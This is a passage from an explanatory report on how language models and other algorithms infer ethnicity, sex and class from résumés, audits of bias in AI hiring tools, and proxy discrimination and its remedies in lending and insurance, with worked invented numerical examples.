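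The guesses were highly accurate, with macro-F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. The researchers then removed one kind of detail at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, after each removal.

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity, macro-F1 | Sex, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
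| Languages and activities | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity. When the researchers removed them, the score fell to 0.130, close to the 0.10 that a model would get by giving everyone the same ethnicity. But they had already removed everything else, so the fall doesn't show that removing only the languages would hide ethnicity.

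The details were also easy to interpret, and real résumés are often less revealing. One Malay version mentioned volunteering at a mosque, and one version for Indian women mentioned a classical Indian dance. The human volunteers who saw all the details identified every candidate's ethnicity.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether models could infer a candidate's background from a résumé without language clues. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, with other details suggesting that the candidate was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine models that anyone can download identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average.

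Every model was always right when the hints were explicit, so a test that used only explicit hints would have shown no difference between the models. With the faintest hints, the best model was right 69.0% of the time and the worst only 8.6%.

Class may be harder to infer from a résumé than ethnicity, because few details identify it as clearly as a language identifies an ethnic group. A scholarship for low-income students comes close, but many résumés list nothing like it. Measuring how well class can be inferred would require a test on résumés from people whose parents' income or occupation is known.

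### Whether recoverable information changes the decision

A model that can identify a candidate's ethnicity when prompted might not use it when evaluating the candidate for a job, so Tan and colleagues compared how the versions fared in two hiring tasks.

In the first task, a model compared each résumé with the added section to the original and chose one or declared a tie. Averaged over the 18 models, the most successful group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. In the second task, the model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the highest score for a job. The average gap was 6.3 percentage points. Résumés with details associated with Chinese men usually did best, while those associated with Indian and Malay candidates tended to do worst.

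Some of the added details may be relevant to a job. A robotics club, which the researchers used as a male activity, could suggest technical skill. But the version associated with Chinese candidates also won most often in all four models tested on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, although an employer in Singapore, where about three quarters of residents are Chinese, might find Mandarin useful.

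Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably reduce the gap. In the first task, the average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, and the effect varied by model.

Chen and Xiao argue that some tests create the preferences they seem to measure. If a model rates two candidates almost equally but has to choose one, a difference of a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, or a tendency to pick whichever résumé comes first, can decide every comparison. The result looks like strong discrimination even if the model would have rated the candidates equal if ties were allowed.

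When Chen and Xiao banned ties, the models mostly chose the first résumé, and comparisons with Anglo candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found in *Can AI Judge You?* that the order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model chose.

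Tan and colleagues allowed ties and ran every comparison in both orders, so these criticisms do not account for their results from Singapore. Their second task has a similar weakness, though, because a résumé that scores 91 when another scores 92 counts as having missed the top, just as if it had scored 50. Such small differences matter in practice only if an employer uses them to choose among many similar applicants.

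When Chen and Xiao had models score candidates one at a time, any consistent difference between the minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. This is reassuring for strong candidates, but the test couldn't show whether a candidate's background would change the decision in a borderline case. Every candidate met all the mandatory requirements and most of the desirable ones, and most models recommended shortlisting all of them.

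### The effect of the university's name

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of candidates' names and schools on how language models rate their résumés. The researchers started with 400 real pairs of a job description and a résumé, covering 40 occupations, and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the candidate's name and school. The schools were Ivy League universities, women's colleges, historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), and lesser-known colleges. Twelve models rated how well each résumé matched the job, from 1 to 10.

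School type affected scores in more occupations than the sex or race suggested by the candidate's name did. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, school type affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for the previous version. The model's average coefficients for sex and race were zero.

The average effects behind these percentages were small. In the comparisons of Ivy League schools with women's colleges and HBCUs, the largest average effect for LLaMA-3.1-70B was 0.034 points on the 10-point scale. GPT-4o's only nonzero coefficient was 0.0097 points. An effect of a hundredth of a point would rarely change who gets an interview, though an average can hide larger effects that run in opposite directions in different occupations.

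The effects were much larger in some older models. LLaMA-1 scored HBCU graduates up to 0.46 points higher than Ivy League graduates, depending on the occupational group. But it was little better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, so few employers would have had reason to use it.

School type is also a poor measure of class. The women's colleges included Wellesley and Smith, which are selective and expensive, while an HBCU mainly suggests that a student is Black. Comparing Harvard with Eastern Michigan University would tell us more about class. Both were in the experiment, but Iso and colleagues don't include coefficients for the lesser-known colleges in their detailed results. They list socioeconomic status among the factors they did not examine.

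*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer effect of prestige. In experiments covering five professional fields, four models gave higher scores to candidates from prestigious institutions, while names associated with different ethnic groups made no significant difference. Publishing in a prestigious journal, which is direct evidence of achievement, raised scores 5.7 times as much as coming from a prestigious institution.

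An elite degree can also help some applicants more than others. *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, tested how models select and rank invented candidates for 385,395 Chinese job advertisements. The candidates' sex, grades and university prestige varied independently. High grades and an elite degree both helped women less than men, and high-achieving women had 35% lower odds of selection than comparable men. If such a man had a 50% chance of selection, a comparable woman would have about a 39% chance.

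An elite degree helped women less than men, which resembles the result for law firms, where clues to a privileged background helped only men. However, the interaction between sex and an elite degree was small (coefficient −0.066). If the coefficient comes from a logistic regression, as the use of odds suggests, the factor by which the degree multiplied the odds was about 6% smaller for women than for men. With hundreds of thousands of advertisements, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

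### Names and other identity cues

Most audits of hiring models change only the candidate's name. Since names hint at both class and race, these tests cannot separate the two.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White. The models answered "yes" or "no" to inviting each candidate to a phone interview for each of about 6,000 American job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, invited candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. A large field experiment with human employers found a similar gap of 1.6 points.

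Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused it. But the evidence for the older generation comes from only one model, so it doesn't establish that older models generally favored White candidates.

Other audits produced only partly similar results. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models rated women and people of color above White men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. Roy and colleagues found that names associated with race and ethnicity had little or no effect in the four models they tested.

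Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames associated with different castes, and again found little or no bias. This is one of the closest tests of bias by class background, since people inherit caste from their families. In one earlier study they cite, models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect of names in interview transcripts.

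A finding of no bias is reassuring only if the test could have detected bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, points out that studies rarely check this. One way to check is to change something that should affect the decision and see whether the score changes. Roy and colleagues also varied the candidates' qualifications and found that numerical scores usually distinguished them better than pass-or-fail judgments did, so a pass-or-fail test may also miss small effects of a name.

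Results can also depend on what the model has to produce. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They varied names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases, but kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

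The average suggested salary was higher for the male versions with every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. A model might therefore invite more women than men to interviews but suggest lower pay for the women. Differences by race were less consistent.

Some of the pay gap came from the descriptive phrases, which followed stereotypes. For example, one applicant was a "technical lead" in the male version and a "people manager" in the female version. In a separate test on 300 résumés, the names, titles and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect.

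The racial comparisons are harder to interpret because the résumés listed different affiliations for each group. The White versions listed a university alumni network, which could also signal class.

### Tests that state a person's class

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 240 questions that explicitly named social classes, such as whether a working-class or an upper-class person should get a job based on first impressions of their clothing. Annotators counted an answer as biased if it favored a class or relied on a stereotype, and as unbiased if the model refused to choose or challenged the question.

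The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral Small. Across all models, it was 25.13% for questions about lifestyle and 2.31% for questions about education and skills. These rates don't show whether the models favored richer or poorer people.

The questions resemble a quiz about stereotypes more than a hiring decision. The models were told to pick one of two people without any information about their qualifications, so the results may partly reflect the problem that Chen and Xiao identified with forced choices. A model that refuses an openly discriminatory question may still be influenced by class when it screens a résumé. Kumar and colleagues, of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, report that indirect clues such as occupation and neighborhood could lead to biased answers without triggering a refusal.

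Nghiem and colleagues ran a more realistic test, although it concerned college admissions and not jobs. They created 30,000 synthetic applicants to American colleges, using published data to reproduce the relationships between family income and other characteristics. Each applicant had grades, test scores and activities, along with four indicators of status:

- whether the applicant qualified for a waiver of the application fee, which depends on family income
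- whether they would be the first in their family to attend college
- the income level of their ZIP code
- whether they went to a public or private high school.

Four small models decided whether to admit the applicants to 60 colleges. One, Llama, rejected almost everyone, so its results provided little information. The other three clearly favored applicants with a fee waiver and those who would be the first in their family to attend college, even after the researchers adjusted for academic performance. In the version that did not state a college's exact acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87.

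ZIP code and high school had much weaker effects in the opposite direction. Moving up one fifth in the ranking of ZIP codes by income multiplied the odds by 1.03 to 1.08, and applicants from private schools had a slight advantage.

Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of admission, or odds of 0.25. A fee waiver would raise the chance to between 32% and 59%. Moving from the poorest fifth of ZIP codes to the richest would raise it only to between 22% and 25%, even though the small multiplier applies four times.

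The models probably treated the two explicit indicators as signs that an applicant had overcome obstacles. American colleges often consider such obstacles, and people who write about admissions discuss them at length. The weak preference for richer ZIP codes suggests that models respond differently to clues whose meaning they have to infer. Job applicants rarely say that they qualified for a fee waiver, so screening models may more often receive indirect clues.

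The effect of making the models explain their decisions is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but in the detailed results, a fee waiver and being the first in the family to attend college generally had weaker effects when models gave reasons. Requiring explanations did reverse some decisions, notably rejections of poorer applicants with weak academic records.

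Models don't favor poorer students in every educational task. The chatbots that recommended universities suggested less prestigious ones to students from "low-class" backgrounds. Colleges have a reason to consider hardship when they admit students, while students may have to consider cost when they choose where to apply. Employers have different aims from both, so neither result is a good guide to what a model will do for them.

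### When prestige is evidence of skill

A model that favors graduates of elite universities may be using good evidence of their skills, rewarding their families' wealth, or both. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of models acting as scientific peer reviewers, found that institutional prestige affected quality scores more consistently than demographic traits did. It discusses whether this effect is prejudice or an informative shortcut for judging quality.

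A university's prestige can be both informative and unfair. In an invented example, a university admits everyone who scores at least 1,300 on an entrance test, and private coaching adds 60 points without making anyone better at a later job. One applicant who would have scored 1,250 pays for coaching and gets in with 1,310. Another scores 1,290 without coaching and doesn't get in. An employer who chooses between them by university will pick the less able one.

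Coaching does not affect whether people far from the cutoff are admitted. If one applicant would have scored 1,450 and another 1,000, only the first will get in whether or not either is coached, and the degree correctly indicates which is more able. Prestige is therefore most reliable when applicants differ greatly in ability and least reliable when they are nearly equal, as many on the edge of a shortlist are.

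How closely a university's prestige reflects its students' family income also depends on how it selects them. Nghiem and colleagues set a correlation of about 0.4 between family income and SAT scores in their synthetic data, compared with about 0.15 for high-school grades. If these figures are realistic, a university's name is a stronger signal of family income when it relies on test scores than when it relies on grades.

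Prestige is also less informative when a résumé contains direct evidence of skill. An employer can learn more about a salesperson from ten years of sales figures than from the name of a university. A model that still gives the university its full weight may be counting the same ability twice.

To find out whether a model's preference is justified, researchers would need to compare the weight it gives to prestige with how well prestige predicts performance at work:

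1. Change the university on otherwise identical résumés and measure how much the model's score changes. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a similar approach with freelancers' profiles to estimate which attributes a model emphasizes and whether its decisions follow a different logic for different groups.
2. Follow people after they start work and fit the equation

   performance = a + b × prestige + c × other qualifications

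Here b shows how much prestige predicts about performance beyond the rest of the résumé. If b is close to zero, the model should give prestige almost no weight. Another test is to compare people from richer and poorer families who went to the same university and have similar qualifications. If those from poorer families perform better, the university's name understates their ability, perhaps because they had to overcome more to get in.

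The second step is difficult because employers see only how well the people they hire perform. If a firm hires graduates of lesser-known universities only when they are outstanding, those employees will probably do as well as its Harvard graduates. Prestige will then seem not to predict performance, even if it does among all applicants. The firm could avoid this by hiring some borderline applicants at random, but few firms would want to. The third step also requires information about employees' families, which most firms don't have.

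None of the hiring audits described here measured later job performance, so they can show how much weight a model gives to a university but not how much it should give. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that outside researchers also lack large collections of résumés with a known correct ranking, and they propose a way to audit screening models without them.

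Researchers can also write résumés in which one candidate is clearly better qualified, as Roy and colleagues did with the help of 15 experts. This tests whether a model recognizes the better candidate, but it can't determine how much a prestigious degree should count, because the researchers must decide that when writing the résumés.

### What masking names and schools can achieve

Masking a name prevents a model from reacting to the name itself. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the candidates differed only in name, so masking it would have removed the whole gap. For nine of the newer models, this would have removed an advantage for candidates with Black names.

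Masking does less when other parts of the résumé differ too. In the salary experiment, even where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, hiding them would have left between two fifths and two thirds of the gap between men and women. The remaining gap came from the descriptive phrases.

Masking does not hide a person's background either, because other details still reveal it. Models could still recover ethnicity from Tan and colleagues' résumés, which had no names, and from Chen and Xiao's, which had neither names nor revealing languages. Software can delete a name or a list of languages by rule, but clues in descriptions of hobbies and community work are spread across many sentences, so removing them reliably may mean deleting the whole section.

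An employer who deleted the activities section from résumés would have to delete it from all of them. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between a résumé with an activities section and the same résumé without it, the models tended to prefer the longer one, whatever background it suggested. Masking software that deleted the section only where it found ethnic clues could therefore put minority applicants at a disadvantage.

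Masking schools has less evidence behind it, since none of these experiments compared a model's decisions before and after hiding them. Hiding schools would prevent a model from rewarding a famous name, but the measured effects were so small in the newest models Iso and colleagues tested that there would be little to gain. It could also hurt some of the people it is supposed to help. A student from a poor family who got into Harvard would lose her strongest credential, while a richer applicant from a lesser-known college would keep the unpaid internships and expensive hobbies on his résumé.

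The admissions experiment suggests a similar risk. Masking fee waivers and first-generation status would remove the information that helped poorer applicants most, but leave the ZIP codes and high schools that slightly favored richer ones. Models that had favored poorer applicants might then favor richer ones.

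## How an estimate of status stands in for a protected characteristic

Income, education and wealth differ between racial groups in many countries. A decision that depends on status therefore tends to affect those groups differently, even if the decision-maker doesn't know anyone's race. This can happen in three ways:

- A decision-maker wants to exclude a racial group and uses status as a cover.
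- A model gives weight to status because status predicts race and race predicts the outcome.
- Status itself predicts the outcome, and more members of one group have low status.

Redlining is the classic example of using a proxy to hide deliberate discrimination. After American laws in the mid-20th century prohibited banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods. A company with detailed data could now find a less obvious proxy than neighborhood. However, Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that unintended discrimination is probably far more common. Deliberate discrimination in employment is already hard to prove, so employers would gain little from elaborate efforts to hide it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) also considers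 accidental discrimination more common, though neither judgment is based on a count of cases.

### When income owes its predictive power to race

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines "proxy discrimination" more narrowly than "disparate impact". Under its definition, a neutral-looking practice counts only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. Redlining meets this condition because the banks wanted to disadvantage such a group. A model can meet it without anyone intending to discriminate, if the protected characteristic predicts the outcome and the model captures some of that predictive power.

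Their example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for Black Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Group members are more likely to have these cancers in the family. If the model had everyone's genetic data, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. The higher price also falls mainly on Black applicants, but their race is probably not why membership predicts claims. With respect to race, the practice would have a disparate impact without being proxy discrimination.

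The same test works for income: add the protected characteristic to the model and see whether the weight on income changes. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of customers from two groups, and that 15% of group A and 50% of group B have low incomes. These are their invented default rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 6% | 11% | 9.85% |
| Higher income | 2% | 7% | 3.85% |
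| Difference | 4 points | 4 points | 6 points |

Within each group, the default rate is 4 percentage points higher for low-income customers than for other customers. A lender that ignores group membership finds a difference of 6 points, because 50 of every 65 low-income customers belong to group B, whose members default more at either income level. The extra 2 points, a third of the weight the lender gives income, therefore come from group membership. That share would rise to all of the weight if income made no difference within either group, and fall to none if income made a 6-point difference within both, in which case group B would default more only because more of its members have low incomes.

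The extra weight hurts poorer people in group A most. Their true risk is 6%, but the lender estimates it at 9.85%. The lender also estimates the risk of better-off people in group B at 3.85%, when it is actually 7%.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three kinds of link that might explain why group membership would predict default among people with the same income. A characteristic may cause the outcome directly, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. It may be related to a cause that is hard to measure, as sex is to careful driving. Or it may be related to a cause that is measurable but missing from the data. For example, if an employer wants tall workers but has no record of height, its model might infer sex from Netflix viewing as a proxy for height.

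For the lender, the missing cause could be savings. If members of group B have less saved than other people with the same income, adding savings to the data could remove the predictive power of group membership. More data can therefore reduce this kind of proxy discrimination, but it also reduces privacy. If the real cause remains unmeasured, the extra data may only make the protected characteristic easier to infer.

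These explanations are hard to separate in practice, as American car and home insurers' use of credit records shows. Critics say the records stand in for race and income. Poorer people do tend to have lower credit scores, and they might also make more claims for small losses. Prince and Schwarcz consider the criticism plausible but not well supported, since much of the evidence suggests that credit records predict claims because they reflect how careful people are. They cite a study, co-written by Schwarcz, which found that one insurer's credit scores did not act as a proxy for income.

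### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use a definition that doesn't depend on why a variable is useful. They look inside a model for any intermediate calculation with two properties:

1. Its result is strongly associated with the protected characteristic. They measure this on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each perfectly predicts the other).
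2. Its result influences the decision. They measure how often the decision would change if the person's result were replaced with that of someone chosen at random.

A bank that accepts applicants from one mostly white zip code and one mostly Black zip code uses zip codes, but not as a proxy for race. In a hypothetical case adapted from research, a bank offers loans to people in white areas who want one and to people in Black areas who don't. The two groups could receive equal numbers of offers, so checking the totals would not reveal the problem. Inspecting the model would show that it first sorts people by area, which is a proxy for race.

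The researchers also tested a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, imagining that a bank would lend only to those who do. They deleted sex from the data before training the model, but the resulting decision tree first split people by relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". The loan decision therefore still depended partly on sex, through the income estimate.

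Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgment whether using a stand-in for a protected characteristic is acceptable. In a Japanese credit dataset, for example, joblessness was associated with sex, but they note that a lender might have a good business reason to consider joblessness.

Their measure of association can be small even when groups differ greatly. In the two-group example, the association between low income and group membership is only about 0.06, although low income is more than three times as common in group B. Datta and colleagues found similar values, 0.051 and 0.060, for two firefighter promotion rules in a US Supreme Court case that arose because so few minority candidates qualified. Even a threshold as low as 0.1 would miss all three associations.

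If a proxy is defined as any variable that is associated with race and influences the decision, income can qualify whether it predicts the outcome by itself or only through its association with race. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares this definition with several others and concludes that no single one is clearly right. He does distinguish the claim that a variable could be used to infer race from the claim that a particular model uses it that way, two claims that people often confuse. Almost any variable could be used to infer race to some degree, so an auditor who looks only for associations can accuse nearly every model of proxy discrimination.

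### A more accurate classifier can widen the gap

Suppose the lender refuses everyone a classifier flags as having a low income. In both groups, the classifier flags 70% of low-income people and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income people flagged | 105 of 150 | 350 of 500 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 170 of 850 | 100 of 500 |
| Accepted | 725 | 550 |
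| Accepted if the classifier were perfect | 850 | 500 |

The acceptance rates are 72.5% for group A and 55% for group B, so group B's rate is 0.76 times group A's. With a perfect classifier, the rates would be 85% and 50%, and the ratio would fall to 0.59.

The reason is in the formula for the share of a group that the classifier flags:

share flagged = low-income share × true-positive rate + (1 − low-income share) × false-positive rate

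The true-positive rate is the share of low-income people the classifier catches (70%), and the false-positive rate is the share of others it wrongly flags (20%). Subtracting group A's share from group B's gives

gap = difference in low-income shares × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The gap for the imperfect classifier is 0.35 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. The gap for the perfect classifier is 0.35 × (1 − 0) = 0.35, or 35 percentage points. A classifier that flagged people at random would have no gap, because its two rates would be equal.

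The perfect classifier, however, makes no mistakes about individuals. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the imperfect one wrongly flags 270 people as having low incomes and misses 195 who do. When these errors are corrected, 170 people in group A gain loans and 45 lose loans they got by mistake, while in group B 100 gain loans and 150 lose them. Group B therefore has 50 fewer acceptances overall, although nobody is refused because of an error.

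A more accurate classifier can produce a smaller gap. A more cautious classifier that correctly flagged 40% of low-income people and wrongly flagged 5% of others would be slightly more accurate overall (77.1% instead of 76.8%), but its gap would be only about 12 points. The gap widens as the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates grows. The formula also assumes that these rates are the same for both groups, which is often untrue of real classifiers.

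### Why deleting race or income leaves the information behind

If race predicts an outcome and no other variable captures the reason more directly, training gives weight to whatever combination of other variables can stand in for race. Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies only leads a model to use less obvious ones. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose training data doesn't include skin color. The bank's model learns that people in one postal code often default. If the postal code is correlated with racial origin, refusing those people harms one group more than others.

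Several weak clues can together replace a strong one. Suppose half of all applicants belong to group B, and each of three independent clues doubles the odds that an applicant belongs to it. An applicant with all three clues has odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%, compared with 67% for someone with only one. The Nielsen browsing model predicted race better than it predicted education, and language models inferred ethnicity from résumés without names, so deleting a race column is unlikely to remove information about race from browsing records or résumés.

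Deleting income from a model's data also fails, because the model can partly reconstruct it from a person's zip code, school, phone and shopping. The reconstructed figure is less accurate than the real one and may contain more information about race, since in a segregated city a person's zip code can reveal more about their race than their income does. Researchers can check for this by comparing people with the same true income. If their estimated incomes differ by race, the estimate contains racial information that true income does not.

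Deleting a characteristic causes no such problem when it has no predictive power of its own. If savings and income fully explained the difference in default rates between the two groups, a model that had both would not predict default any better by reconstructing group membership. Group B could still have a lower acceptance rate, but only because its members had less money.

It can also be hard to tell what a model has learned to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tested whether a model trained on law-school applicants predicted grades better than it predicted high family income. The model's AUC was higher for grades (0.65) than for income (0.54), but it failed the test because, after calibration, its income predictions had smaller errors than its grade predictions for 92% of applicants.

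This is weak evidence that the model could identify rich families. Only about 8% of applicants were in the high-income category, so a model that gave everyone an 8% chance of being in it would have a small error for the other 92%, without using any information about their families.

### Dropping or adjusting proxies

The simplest remedy is to drop variables that are closely associated with a protected characteristic. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. According to Barocas and Selbst, Evolv removed this variable because residential segregation could make it a proxy for race, while other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong an association must be to cause concern, or how relevant a variable must be to justify keeping it.

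Average associations can also miss rare values that strongly indicate a person's group. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) found that in a widely used census dataset, being born in "United States" had a stronger average association with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did. For the few people who have them, those three values are much better evidence of belonging to that group. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore looks for the value or range where a group is most concentrated, and adjusts the threshold for the group's size.

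In Californian census data from 2018, this test flagged education as a proxy for race. People in the category "some other race" made up about 12% of the population but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education from a model that predicted incomes above $50,000 lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The loss may be small because other variables contained much of the same information. If so, removing education would also have left much of the racial information in the model.

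Sharma proposes adjusting education instead of deleting it. A second model, trained with data on race, uses a person's other characteristics to raise or lower their education value until no range of values reveals much about race. At one setting, this reduced the highest concentration from 29% to 16% while keeping about three quarters of the accuracy that education had added. The method doesn't need anyone's race once it is in use. But it adjusts one variable at a time, so several variables together could still reveal race.

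Datta and colleagues repair the model by replacing part of its calculation with a constant. In their loan model, the repair kept the question about relationship status and replaced a later question about education. This reduced the influence of sex, but it also removed a direct indicator of socioeconomic status.

### Training with race, then averaging it out

A less intuitive remedy, which Prince and Schwarcz take from the economists Pope and Sydnor, is to include race when training the model and neutralize it afterward. The lender from the first example would proceed as follows:

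1. It includes group membership in the training data. The fitted model is then: default risk = 2% + 4 points for a low income + 5 points for belonging to group B.
2. It replaces each person's group with the population average. Half of the customers belong to group B, so everyone gets 2.5 points.
3. It now estimates the risk at 8.5% for anyone with a low income and 4.5% for anyone else.

Income now has a weight of 4 points, its real effect within each group, instead of 6. Deleting group membership before training would have brought back the 2 extra points.

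The drawback is that the model underestimates group B's average risk (6.5% instead of 9%) and overestimates group A's (5.1% instead of 2.6%). If the lender sets interest rates by estimated risk, group A subsidizes group B. Some people would consider this subsidy the purpose of a ban on using race, and others would consider it unfair.

The correction may also leave every decision unchanged. If the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 8%, it refuses all low-income applicants both before and after the correction. Acceptance rates remain 85% and 50% because the correction removes only the part of income's weight that came from group membership, and a larger share of group B's applicants still have low incomes.

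Prince and Schwarcz consider the approach promising but list several difficulties. The firm has to collect data on race and measure how well race predicts the outcome, which might encourage deliberate discrimination. Courts might object to the use of race during training. The calculation is also much harder for complex models than for one with three terms.

### Rules about causes

Regulators could instead require a plausible causal explanation for each variable. In 2019 New York's financial regulator adopted such a requirement for life insurers that use data from outside sources. Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the idea with a model that estimates life expectancy from photographs. Baggy eyes might indicate a lack of sleep, which can shorten life, but it is hard to think of a similar explanation for a hairstyle.

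This rule would exclude some odd proxies, but probably not income, since people can easily see why income might affect repayment. An inventive insurer could probably also justify using many shopping habits with a plausible explanation, because Prince and Schwarcz would not require definitive proof.

A stricter rule would specify which causal paths may affect a decision. It might allow race to affect a loan decision through wages and the ability to repay, but not through the applicant's neighborhood. An auditor could test this by changing only the zip code in an application and checking whether the score changes. Comparing people who live in different zip codes would not isolate the effect of the zip code, because those people also differ in many other ways.

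It is hard to agree on the paths because someone has to draw a diagram of what causes what, and data alone is rarely enough to tell whether it is right. People may also disagree about which paths to allow. If employers paid members of group B less because of their race, the path through wages includes discrimination too, even though the lender did not commit it.

### Constraints on outcomes

The last approach is to limit the difference in results. Suppose a regulator requires group B's acceptance rate to be at least 0.8 times group A's, and the lender can identify low incomes perfectly. It could comply in at least three ways:

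| Method | Accepted in group A | Accepted in group B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 180 low-income people from group B only | 850 | 680 | Treats people with the same income differently by group |
| Accept 47% of low-income people from each group | 921 | 737 | Lends to about 308 people it would have refused |
| Refuse 225 better-off people in group A | 625 | 500 | Harms group A without helping anyone in group B |

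All three meet the target, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell whether a constraint has helped anyone. A lender that accepts the same share of low-income people from both groups avoids treating applicants differently by race, but it must accept more low-income applicants to reach the target.

Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the conflict as a paradox. A firm must ignore race to avoid treating people differently because of it, but must consider race to avoid unequal results. He proposes altering the data before training. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst relate the conflict to two theories of discrimination law. Under the first, the wrong is classifying people by race, and under the second, it is keeping disadvantaged groups at the bottom. Accepting extra people only from group B would be hard to defend under the first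 theory and easier under the second.

Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* proposes a different constraint, under which the law would presume discrimination if a model's classifications shared more than a set amount of information with race or another protected characteristic. A rejected applicant would not have to identify which of a hundred variables caused the disparity, and it may not have a single cause.

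A test that limits how much information decisions share with group membership can penalize accuracy. In the two-group example, the imperfect classifier's decisions share 0.024 bits with group membership, out of a possible 1 bit, and the perfect classifier's share 0.105 bits. A threshold between these values would fail the perfect classifier and pass the imperfect one, which wrongly refuses 270 people.

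### The case for using income

Many people consider income a legitimate ground for some decisions, even though it is unequally distributed. A lender that ignores it may give people loans they can't repay, which harms both the borrowers and the lender. Sharma points out that credit scores also differ between demographic groups, yet lenders accept them.

Hiding relevant information can also lead decision-makers to rely more on race. Prince and Schwarcz discuss "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on initial job applications. Research they cite suggests these laws may have widened racial gaps in hiring, because some employers assumed Black applicants were more likely to have a record. Similarly, a lender that cannot see income might judge applicants by their neighborhoods and refuse a well-paid nurse who lives in a poor area.

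When a decision is meant to take need into account, removing income can hurt poorer people of every race. Hiding applicants' fee waivers in college admissions could have this effect. Remedies that focus only on race can also overlook poorer people. For example, if the lender meets its target by accepting 180 more people from group B, all 150 low-income applicants in group A are still refused.

In other decisions, removing income would help poorer people. If the lender in the first example had no information about income or anything related to it, it would estimate everyone's risk at the average of 5.8%. Low-income customers would pay less than if the lender knew their incomes, and better-off customers would pay more. So hiding income can hurt or help the poor, depending on whether a low income counts for or against them.

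Estimating income accurately also doesn't answer the complaint that the differences in income are unjust. Barocas and Selbst call some models "too good" because they correctly detect an unequal distribution of the qualities an employer or lender wants, and part of that inequality may come from earlier discrimination. A lender with a perfect classifier would judge every applicant's income correctly even if group B hadn't had a fair chance to earn as much as group A.

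When income is a legitimate ground for a decision, that supports using a person's actual income, which a lender can check from payslips or bank statements. It is a much weaker argument for estimating income from browsing history or social media, because the estimate adds errors and may also bring in information about race.

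## Why errors differ between groups and how they are measured

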